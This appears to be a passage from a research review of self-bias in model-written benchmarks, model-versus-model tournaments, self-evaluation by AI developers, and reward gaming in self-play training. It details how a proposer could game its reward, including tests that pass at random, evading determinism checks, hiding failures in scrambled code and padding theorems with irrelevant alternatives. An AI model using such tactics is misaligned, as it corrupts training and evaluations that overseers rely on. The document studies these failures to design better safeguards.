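Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes separately, by letting the model control only one part of the benchmark at a time.

| Possible cause | What the model controlled | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | The questions, which another model then reworded and labelled | 0.025 | 0.008 |
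| Style | The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are approximate, because the three effects add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics) and so must overlap. The figures for the subject effect are less certain than the others because OpenAI's o3-mini did the annotation instead of humans.

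Wrong answers in a benchmark's key help the model that wrote them. Suppose model A writes 100 questions and gets the answers to 12 of them wrong, about the average error rate in the study. A and its rival B each answer 80 of the other 88 questions correctly. On the remaining 12, A repeats its mistakes and B gives the right answers. B has answered 92 questions correctly and A only 80, but when both are scored against A's answer key, A gets 92 points and B gets 80.

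A model that writes the answer key can gain an advantage even if it doesn't repeat every mistake. Suppose model A gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. If A writes the key and later takes the test, its two answers will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A rival that always answers correctly will match A's key only 30% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that, on average across a group of models, a model matches its own labels at least as often as it matches those of a randomly chosen member of the group. The two rates are equal only if all the models give each answer with the same probability.

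Writing the answer key doesn't help every model on every question. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the same wrong answer otherwise, matches its own labels only 52% of the time, but would score 60% with an accurate key. With two possible answers, a model's own key helps it only on questions that it usually gets wrong.

### When the author also marks the answers

Some tasks, such as translation, have no single correct answer, so a model that writes its own benchmark also has to mark the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, studied this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training text: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text marked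 the translations from 1 to 6. The marking prompt didn't include the name of the model that had produced the translation.

The researchers turned the marks into ranks, where 1 is best. The averages below are all under 2 because translations often tied.

| Author of the benchmark | Gemini's average rank | GPT-4.1's average rank | Claude's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
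| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Leaving aside each model's result on its own benchmark, Gemini ranked ahead of GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 ahead of Claude. Claude came last on both of the other models' benchmarks, so a customer choosing a translator could have got the opposite answer by using Claude's.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other models' benchmarks, so a negative number means bias in the model's own favour. They measured the effect of writing separately by having another scoring program mark the translations, and the effect of marking by having the models mark translations of human-written texts.

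| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Marked the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The researchers conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's results clearly fit that conclusion. All three models showed more self-bias when they did both the writing and the marking than when they only did the writing. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias when they did both than when they only did the marking, though this comparison is rough because the texts were different.

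The benchmarks favoured the models that wrote them partly because the models avoided text they couldn't translate. When Gemini wrote a Bemba text together with its English translation, the scoring program gave an average error score of 2.7, compared with 8.5 when Gemini wrote the text alone. But the benchmarks still favoured the models when they wrote only the original text, so this avoidance can't be the whole explanation.

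Each model's texts also resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even on different subjects. Some of Gemini's and GPT-4.1's texts broke down into repetition. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated one word more than 50 times, then translated the whole passage into a few normal sentences. Overall, Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up its own broken texts. But Claude's texts never broke down this way, and Claude had the largest self-bias when it did both jobs.

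### Where the evidence is weaker

Xu and colleagues had no human marks for these translations, so they used the other two models' rankings as the standard instead. If Gemini and GPT-4.1 both rank Claude's translations too low, some of Claude's apparent self-bias is accurate scoring. The separate scoring program helps to rule this out for the writing stage, but not for the marking stage.

Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in a language they knew well. When they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, it never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. For translation from Chinese into English, Gemini gave all three models at least 5.998 out of 6. Those scores are weak evidence of fairness because they are too close to the maximum to show favouritism. The result for English texts is better evidence, since translating into Bemba or Aymara leaves more room for mistakes.

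A test in a widely used language can still be unfair. The researchers also had the models write and mark general chatbot questions, and describe the self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba.

A model may write a more reliable benchmark when it isn't one of the models being compared. The benchmarks written by all three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order. A developer could therefore reasonably use a strong model's benchmark to compare weaker models, but not to compare the strong model with its closest rivals.

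### Remedies

Yuan and colleagues built SILENCER, a system in which several models write tests and correct one another's work. The models pool their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Each model then sees how the others answered its questions, with their reasoning, and decides whether to change its labels. Finally, the system combines the tests into one, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test's, and recalculates the weights until they stabilize.

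The mathematics results show how much each stage contributed. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Each model writes alone | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared topics, rewording and label checks | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| The same, with tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
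| The same, with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full system raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

Most of the reduction came from combining the tests. If three models contribute equally, each wrote only a third of the questions, so it should keep about a third of its advantage. A third of 0.100 is 0.033, and the researchers measured 0.031. With seven models the advantage was 0.008, somewhat less than a seventh of 0.100. Evaluators who don't have SILENCER's other tools can therefore get most of the benefit by having several models write questions.

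Although wrong labels were the main cause of self-bias, the label checks alone reduced it in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111. According to o3-mini, they raised the share of correct labels from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the mistakes remained, probably because the model that wrote each question still made the final decision on its label. Giving that decision to someone else, or to a program that can calculate the answer, should work better.

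The weights depend on the majority being right. If five of the seven models writing tests are closely related and share a mistake, their tests will agree with the combined test, and the system will reduce the weight of the two that disagree. Since the weights removed only another 0.008 of self-bias in mathematics, an evaluator with many related models might do better without them.

Xu and colleagues tried using more varied texts. They compared the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled the rest with the 50 that most resembled the rest. When the separate program marked the translations, the varied set reduced Gemini's self-bias from −0.24 to −0.17 and GPT-4.1's from −0.30 to −0.20, while Claude's went from −0.21 to slightly above zero. The varied set did not remove the bias when the model that wrote the texts also marked the translations. Claude's was still −0.60, and GPT-4.1's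 barely changed.

### Tournaments in which models test one another

Some researchers let models write questions that favor themselves, but make the models compete. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had six models take turns writing short Python programs and predicting the programs' output. Running a program gives the correct answer, so the model that wrote it can't benefit from a wrong label, although it can still choose programs that suit it.

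The prompt encouraged this. Under the prompt's stated rules, a model would earn a point for each sufficiently new question it wrote and a point for each question it answered correctly, including its own. The prompt also included an instruction to write questions that the model could answer but its competitors could not. The actual ranking used a different method, based on how well the models answered, but the models weren't told this.

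At first, not every model did best on its own questions. Gould and colleagues then kept a question only if the model that wrote it had answered it correctly more than 55% of the time. Among the remaining questions, four of the six models had their largest advantage over the others on the ones they had written, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close. None of the questions written by the sixth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, passed the filter.

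This filter could produce much of the effect by itself. Suppose two models each solve half of all questions, independently of each other. If one of them writes the test and keeps only the questions it solved, it will score 100% and the other will score about 50%. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had worked out how to favour themselves, though an agent could easily do so by trying each question first and keeping the ones it solves.

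The models, which were from 2024 and 2025, made limited use of information about the game. Seeing past questions and scores helped some of them adjust the difficulty of their questions but had little effect on the ranking. The researchers expected more capable models to use this information better.

Later tournaments removed the reward for answering one's own questions. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and solve the ones the other models wrote. Half of a model's final rating came from solving problems and half from the average difficulty of the ones it wrote. *MathDuels* estimated difficulty with a standard formula in which the chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between the solver's ability and the problem's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

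Rewarding difficulty creates a new incentive to supply wrong answers, because a problem with a wrong answer key looks extremely hard. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, wrote a sound problem but supplied the wrong answer. Its key would have marked 15 of the 17 models that attempted the problem wrong, though all 15 gave the right answer. To prevent this, GPT-5.4 checked every problem that at least one solver appeared to have missed. It could correct the answer or throw the problem out, and it threw out 11 of the 570. If a model's answer to its own problem was wrong, its credit for that problem was capped at the average for problems it had answered correctly.

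GPT-5.4 was also a contestant, and got the highest rating for solving. The researchers repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time and chose the same answer 99.4% of the time, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have favoured itself much. But Gemini was a contestant too, and came first overall, so a judge from outside the tournament would have been better.

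*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament among ten models, with three outside models as judges. The model writing a question had to supply an answer and a way to verify it, and all three judges had to accept the question before the opponent saw it. The judges rejected 30% of the questions Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, though it correctly answered 91.3% of the questions other models wrote. Some rejected questions came with working that contradicted the answer, and others had a flaw that the model writing them noticed but did not fix. These failures look more like carelessness than manipulation.

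The scoring rules give a model less reason to be careful than they seem to. A model loses one point when its question is rejected, and its opponent gains one point for correctly answering a valid question, so the model falls one point further behind in either case. To win the match, it should therefore ask the question most likely to be both accepted and answered incorrectly, even if another question would be less likely to be rejected. Rejections do count against the separate score that Chen and colleagues report for asking questions.

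The questions seem to have exposed real weaknesses. In subjects where a model had already failed a question, it failed 18.3% of later questions from other authors, compared with 3.6% in subjects where it hadn't. But people haven't systematically checked the judges' decisions, so mistakes that all three judges share could remain.

In the marbles game in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), a model writes a question and a reference answer, and a judge model compares the opponent's reply with that answer. If the judge trusts the reference answer, a model can win by writing a wrong one, because the judge will mark a correct reply wrong. *Ask-E* (2026) avoids this by testing how well a model writes questions. A model scores well if its questions match another model's level of ability, and other models supply the answers.

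### Did anyone tell the author it would take the test?

SKATE told the models writing its questions that those questions would count towards their own scores. LivingArena also told its question-writing models how they would be scored, but they didn't have to answer their own questions. In the prompts they published for their benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues didn't tell the model writing the questions that it would also take the test, so the self-bias in those studies is best explained as bias without any motive.

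None of these experiments shows whether telling a model that it will take the test changes what it writes, because none compared models that knew with models that didn't. LivingArena came closest, but both versions of its prompt explained the scoring rule. One version left out the running scores and the instructions to attack an opponent's weaknesses. Removing these hardly changed the share of questions that the judges rejected (24.4% to 25.1%) or the share that defeated the opponent (7.4% to 8.0%).

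Researchers could test directly, with few resources, whether a model adapts its questions to the reward. They could ask it for two sets of questions, telling it that it will answer one set itself and that a rival will answer the other. Both models would then answer both sets. If the question writer's advantage were larger on the set it expected to answer, that would suggest it had adapted its questions. Repeating the experiment at different stages of training could show whether the habit grows as the model is rewarded.

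### Developers whose models help to evaluate themselves

AI developers are starting to use their own models in the evaluations that inform release decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports, citing the card's section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure, that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the system meant to measure it.

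Debugging can raise a score unfairly even if the model has no such goals and every correction is right. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the grading program wrongly fails five of those and wrongly passes five others. The mistakes cancel, and the score is 60. Someone who wants to know why the model failed will look at the failures, find the five correct solutions among them and fix their grades. The score is now 65, because nobody looked at the passes and the five wrong ones still count. Human engineers can make the same mistake. Checking a random sample of passes as well as failures would help.

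According to a critical review of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, most of the card's contents came from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. In April 2026, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment report for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos commented publicly that the evaluation had taken place under time pressure. Mythos was willing to criticise the process, but it may still share the blind spots of the model it reviewed, since both come from the same developer.

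Outside researchers also use a developer's model to check work about that developer. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, given certain assumptions. Kwa noted that Claude, Anthropic's model, had checked the mathematics but no second person had. This is a fairly small problem because anyone can repeat the calculation.

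Claims based on a company's internal records are much harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had earlier explained that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

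If the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with, say, 13% of the work that people led, the February estimate would have been at least 13%. It was below 1%, so any such error was small in February, but it may have grown by August. People and Claude may have been sharing far more of the work by then, which makes it harder to say who led a project, and a model might tend to credit Claude in such cases. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a sample of the August projects without seeing the model's ratings, with extra attention to those where Claude and a person both did much of the work.

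## Self-play training and the gaming of the proposer's reward

In self-play training, a proposer's reward, unlike a benchmark score, changes how the proposer writes later tasks. The proposer can therefore drift into writing tasks that earn high rewards but teach the solver nothing, without any model planning it.

### How the loop works

A round of self-play usually goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
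2. A program or a model rejects the broken ones and works out how to mark the rest.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, often eight.
4. The solver earns a reward for each successful attempt. The proposer earns a reward that depends on the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeeded.
5. Training adjusts both of them, and the next round begins.

The proposer and the solver can be separate copies of one model, or a single model that receives different prompts. (Papers also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer or injector.)

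Researchers reward the proposer for tasks of middling difficulty because those should teach the solver most. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus the task's average reward. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the success gets a weight of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, so the absolute weights add up to 1.75. This total rises to 3 with two successes and peaks at 4 with four. In general, it is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the solve rate.

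You can't tell from a solve rate why the solver sometimes fails. The task may be just beyond what it can reliably do, the marking may be partly random, or the wording may have two meanings. Any of these can produce four successes out of eight, and a proposer rewarded only on the solve rate gets the same reward in each case.

### Earlier proposers and their rewards

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or repeat it from the same starting point, and loses reward for every step it takes. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>), where *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob take.

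Suppose Alice and Bob have 80 steps between them. If Alice takes 10 and Bob takes 25, Alice earns 15 units. If Bob never succeeds, the formula counts the 70 remaining steps as Bob's, so Alice earns 60. But if Alice takes 40 steps, only 40 remain for Bob, so Alice earns nothing even if Bob fails. Alice therefore earns most from the shortest tasks that Bob can't yet do. Alice earns nothing from trivial tasks, because Bob finishes them as fast as Alice did. Impossible tasks can't arise in the version where Bob repeats Alice's actions, because Alice has to do each task first.

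Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed that in simple worlds with no randomness, once neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, Bob knows the quickest route between any two states and Alice's reward is zero. The proposer therefore gets no reward when the solver has nothing left to learn, which isn't true of later rewards for language models.

OpenAI's robotics team applied the idea to a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021). Alice moves objects on a table, and Bob has to recreate the arrangement. Alice earns a reward when Bob fails, which discourages easy goals. As before, Alice has to reach each goal first, so Bob can also learn by imitating Alice.

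PAIRED, introduced by Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2020, lets the proposer design a whole environment, such as a maze, without having to solve it. A proposer rewarded for the solver's failures could wall off the exit. PAIRED therefore trains a second solver and rewards the proposer for regret, the amount by which the second solver outscores the first. If neither solver can leave the maze, both score zero and the proposer gets no reward. A maze whose exit opens at random would also give the proposer no reward on average if the reward compared the two solvers' average scores. If it compared the second solver's best attempt with the first solver's average, the proposer would be rewarded for the second solver's luck.

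In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to reasoning problems by having a single language model write short Python programs and then answer questions about them. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct a program from examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right. The proposer earns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Otherwise it earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

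The formula gives the highest rewards to tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved four times earns 0.5. The training still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from about 40% to 50%, slightly above similar models trained on problems that people had selected.

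### When the solver also supplies the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, extended the method to mathematics problems written in ordinary language, where no program can check the answer. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share *p* of the answers match that label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

which is 1 when half of them match and 0.4 when eight in ten do. A penalty discourages repetition: if a quarter of a batch consists of near-copies of one question, each of them loses 0.25.

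This reward measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are right. Suppose the proposer asks how many odd numbers there are between 1 and 10. If half the answers count 1 and say five, and the other half say four, the proposer earns the full reward for a badly worded question. A clear but demanding question that the solver gets right eight times out of ten earns less than half as much. Huang and colleagues discard questions with very low agreement, partly because these are often ambiguous, but a question with two equally natural readings falls in the middle of the range they keep.

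The questions became harder, but their labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and the share of labels rated correct fell from 79% to 63%. With Gemini as the checker, it fell from 71% to 49%.

R-Zero raised one small model's average on mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points over three rounds. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised it by about 2.4 points, so training the proposer seems to have helped. Performance fell sharply in the fourth round. Wrong labels can't fully explain such declines, because a smaller model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while a larger one kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right.

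Using one model for both roles worked less well than using two. The single model's performance peaked in the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct, compared with 49% for separate models. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is overconfidence, which would resemble the shared mistakes behind self-bias in benchmarks.

Other researchers have changed the reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a term for disagreement among several versions of the solver. This could help find questions that are hard for more than one model, but it could also reward ambiguous questions that the versions interpret differently. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), on training models to use tools with images, points out that uncertainty measures how confused the solver is, not whether a problem needs a tool.

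### The solve rate that pays best

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model to plant bugs in real software and repair them. As the proposer, the model plants a bug and earns 1 − 1.8*s* if the bug is valid, where *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed. It earns −0.8 if all the attempts fail or all succeed, and −1 if the bug is invalid. In an appendix first published in December 2025, the researchers analyse how a capable enough proposer could exploit rewards of this kind.

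The proposer can influence the true chance *p* that an attempt succeeds, but the measured solve rate also depends on luck. If the solver makes *G* attempts and *k* succeed, the reward is *r*(*k*/*G*). Averaging over every possible number of successes gives the expected reward:

*R*(*p*) = Σ C(*G*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*G*−*k*</sup> *r*(*k*/*G*),

where C(*G*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed.

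Take the simple reward *r*(*s*) = *s*(1 − *s*). The average of *s* is *p*, and the average of *s*² is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*G*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*R*(*p*) = (1 − 1/*G*) *p*(1 − *p*).

With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success on a task. The reward peaks at 0.219 when *p* is 0.5, so the proposer does best if every task has an even chance of success.

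The sum also simplifies for the reward that Wei and colleagues used. With eight attempts, it becomes 1 − 1.8[*p* + (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>].

| True chance that a repair succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 75% | Almost 0 | −0.35 |

A bug that the solver repairs exactly once in eight attempts earns the most, 0.775. But if the proposer aims for bugs with a 12.5% chance of repair, all eight attempts will fail about a third of the time, and the proposer will lose 0.8 whenever that happens. By this formula, the best target is about a 26% chance of repair, though Wei and colleagues put it at around 20%. Absolute Zero's reward has the same best target with eight attempts, because one reward is a rescaled version of the other.

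### How a proposer could stop the solver learning

A proposer that also controls the test can hit its target pass rate whatever the solver does. It can write a test that ignores the repair and passes at random 26% of the time, so a perfect repair and an empty one have the same chance of passing. The proposer's expected reward then stays at 0.37 per task indefinitely, and the solver has nothing to learn. This is an extreme use of control over resolution, because the author resolves its own question at random.

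Wei and colleagues consider several defences and find a way round each:

- The trainers could run each test twice and reject it if the results differ, much as Absolute Zero does with its programs. But the test could calculate its "random" number from the text of the repaired code. The same repair would then always get the same result, while eight different repairs would still get eight separate draws.
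- They could require the original, bug-free code to pass. The test could recognise that code and always pass it.
- They could take the test away from the proposer. The proposer could then put the random failure in the software itself, and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver couldn't find it.

Even a proposer with much less freedom could keep challenging the solver with only one narrow kind of difficulty. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the proposer sets long multiplication problems and adds digits as the solver improves, so the solve rate stays the same.

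The proposer can do the same by joining several small tasks and requiring the solver to get them all right. If the solver has an independent 80% chance of getting each task right, it has a 26% chance of completing a chain of six. To keep that chance near 26%, the proposer needs a chain of 13 when the solver reaches 90% on each task, and a chain of 26 when it reaches 95%. Every task in the chain can be clear and correctly marked, so the chain would pass a check for broken tasks. The solver makes fewer mistakes on the same small tasks but never sees a different kind of problem.

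Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent proposer might not devise the best strategy if it didn't know how its training worked. Training might still produce a cruder version of that strategy without the proposer planning it. Ordinary software tests sometimes fail at random because of timing or network problems. A proposer that happened to choose one would often get a middling solve rate, and the reward would make it more likely to choose similar tests later.

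The researchers therefore advise against letting the proposer optimise its reward fully, because that would eventually end the solver's progress. In chess, by contrast, a program plays better the more thoroughly it exploits the rules. The researchers recommend basing tasks on a large and varied body of real material, such as existing software, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. The proposer could still learn to write valid tasks and roughly judge their difficulty.

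### What the trained system did

Self-play SWE-RL improved its model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than that model on both benchmarks throughout training, although its self-play training included no bugs described in ordinary language.

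The solver improved less when Wei and colleagues trained it only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs instead of new ones. The instructions for writing bugs also mattered. When asked simply to introduce a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It produced more useful tasks when told to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes to the software.

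The solve-rate reward, however, contributed very little. Wei and colleagues replaced it with one that gave 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, and the solver did almost as well. They suggest the solve rate is too noisy a signal to learn from. If the solver's true chance of fixing a bug is 26%, a rate measured from eight attempts will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. A single number also gives the proposer little information about what made a bug hard.

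This weakens the result as evidence against the theoretical argument. The danger comes from a proposer that learns to exploit its reward, and the proposer in this experiment seems to have learned little from the exploitable part. The run was also fairly short (150 training steps). A longer run with a clearer signal would be a better test.

The proposer had some opportunity to manipulate the marking. The training system restored the software's original test files before judging a repair, so the proposer couldn't cheat by rewriting those. But the proposer also wrote the script that ran the tests and the program that read the results, and it could have used either to make repairs pass or fail at random.

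### Theorems full of "or"

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for longer and found that the proposer's tasks got worse. They wanted to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one as practice. The proposer earned 1 − *s* for each practice theorem, or nothing if the solver never proved it or if it was among the easiest 30% in the batch.

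Late in the run, over 80% of the proposer's theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% in the original set. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as the originals.

Such theorems could earn a reward because they can be made harder without adding any new mathematics. To prove "If *n* is even, then *n*² is even, or *n* is prime, or *n*³ + 5 is a multiple of 7," the solver needs only the first part, but it has to work out which part to prove, and adding more irrelevant parts makes that search harder. The number of parts may therefore have served as a single way to adjust the difficulty, like the number of digits in long multiplication.

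Lean couldn't detect this, because the theorems were true and the proofs were correct. A researcher who tracked only the amount of training data would have thought training was going well, since the proposer was now producing far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy was a Guide, a third copy of the model that scores the quality of each practice theorem out of eight: up to five points for relevance to the unsolved theorem, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complex, for example because it joins several unrelated alternatives, the total is zero. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so the proposer earns nothing for such a theorem, however well its difficulty matches the solver's ability.

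With the Guide, theorems with "or" conclusions stayed about as common as in the original set. The problem grew during training only under the reward without the Guide, as one would expect if the proposer had learned to exploit that reward.

The Guide's effect on the solver was smaller. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of theorems that each method would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point difference is only just large enough to take seriously. The Guide version's lead throughout training is more convincing.

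The solver did better with even the deteriorating proposer than with one that never learned, because it soon mastered the kinds of theorem that a fixed proposer could write. Training with either proposer worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems alone. But a proposer that never saw the unsolved theorems and had no Guide gave no advantage over ordinary training. It produced plenty of difficult theorems, but practising on them didn't help the solver prove the target theorems.

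After around 200 rounds of training on the theorems with the Guide, the model had proved more of them than a related model almost 100 times its size. The larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, though.

The Guide relied partly on people finding flaws in advance. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues repeatedly read the proposer's theorems, looked for flaws, and changed the Guide's prompt to penalise them. The final prompt specifically mentions conclusions with several unrelated alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep penalising a flaw that people have already noticed, but not that the Guide would have detected that flaw without help or would detect a new one.

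The researchers also kept the Guide fixed during training, so it couldn't learn to be more lenient towards the proposer, but it couldn't learn which practice theorems helped either. They expect that harder problems will need a Guide that learns, perhaps by rewarding theorems that the solver practised on shortly before it proved the original one. Someone would then have to design that reward and protect it from gaming too.

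### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the reward for difficulty with an estimate of how much a task would help the solver on other problems. The most direct method would be to train a copy of the solver on the task and then test it. SOAR, an earlier system, does this for groups of tasks, but each round requires many extra training runs. CompassPlay uses an approximation that needs less compute.

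It relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the solver's parameters, that shows how the solver's error on a problem would change if that parameter changed slightly. Let *g* be the gradient for a proposed task with a correct solution, and *g*<sub>ref</sub> the gradient for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. A small training step of size *η* on the task reduces the error on the reference problems by about

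*η* (*g* · *g*<sub>ref</sub>),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

The proposer could increase this quantity by writing tasks with very large gradients, even if those gradients pointed in a worse direction. CompassPlay therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

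Suppose the solver has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (3, 4). A task with gradient (6, 8) earns 1, while a task with gradient (4, −3) earns 0, even if the solver succeeds on both equally often. A task with gradient (30, 0) has a larger dot product with the reference than (6, 8) does (90 versus 50), but its cosine similarity is only 0.6.

The researchers tested this reward in Absolute Zero's coding setup, using as the reference 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, CompassPlay raised the average score from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding benchmarks and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. Over three runs of each method, the coding gain is fairly reliable, but the mathematics scores varied so much that the gain there could be due to chance.

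Some of the lead also comes from extra computing time. Calculating the gradients made each step slower, so 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) instead of 71. The two methods were about equal at 60 GPU-hours, and CompassPlay then moved slightly ahead.

The experiment gives another reason to doubt the solve-rate reward. In a single run with no reward for the proposer, the model scored 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics, so Absolute Zero's reward seems to have raised the coding score by about two points without improving the mathematics score.

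In a second experiment, on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, the new reward was easy to game. The proposer wrote a variation on a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference was that theorem's proof. A copy has nearly the same proof, so its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the reference's. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies of the ones in the prompt. In an earlier round that the researchers checked in detail, 77.5% were identical apart from the names. Copying was rare when the reward was for difficulty alone.

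The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the original. An exact copy then gets no reward, and the rate of close copying stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to the end. A reward for new wording alone did worse than the reward for difficulty, so the gradients helped.

With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, and it used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 it led by only 21 theorems, 2,031 to 2,010. The researchers ran each method only once, so another run could easily change that gap.

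A measure of shared wording can also miss copies. When the researchers compared the raw wording of one round's theorems with the originals, they flagged only 1.5% as near-copies, but after they standardised the names, the figure rose to about 4.5%. Hiding the reference from the proposer, as in the coding experiment, would remove the easiest way to copy it, but someone other than the proposer would have to supply a separate set of problems with known solutions.

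## Checks that keep self-written training tasks valid

Bailey and colleagues' Guide and CompassPlay both change the proposer's reward to get better tasks. Trainers can also keep bad tasks from the solver with a validity gate, a check that a self-written task must pass before the system uses it for training or scoring. The solver learns only from tasks that pass, and its reward shapes what it learns from them.

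Suppose each task is a short Python program, and the solver has to predict what it prints. A validity check could run every program twice and reject any that crashes or prints something different the second time. The reward could be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Although this reward is accurate, it is useless for a program that prints a random number, because the solver can only earn it by a lucky guess.

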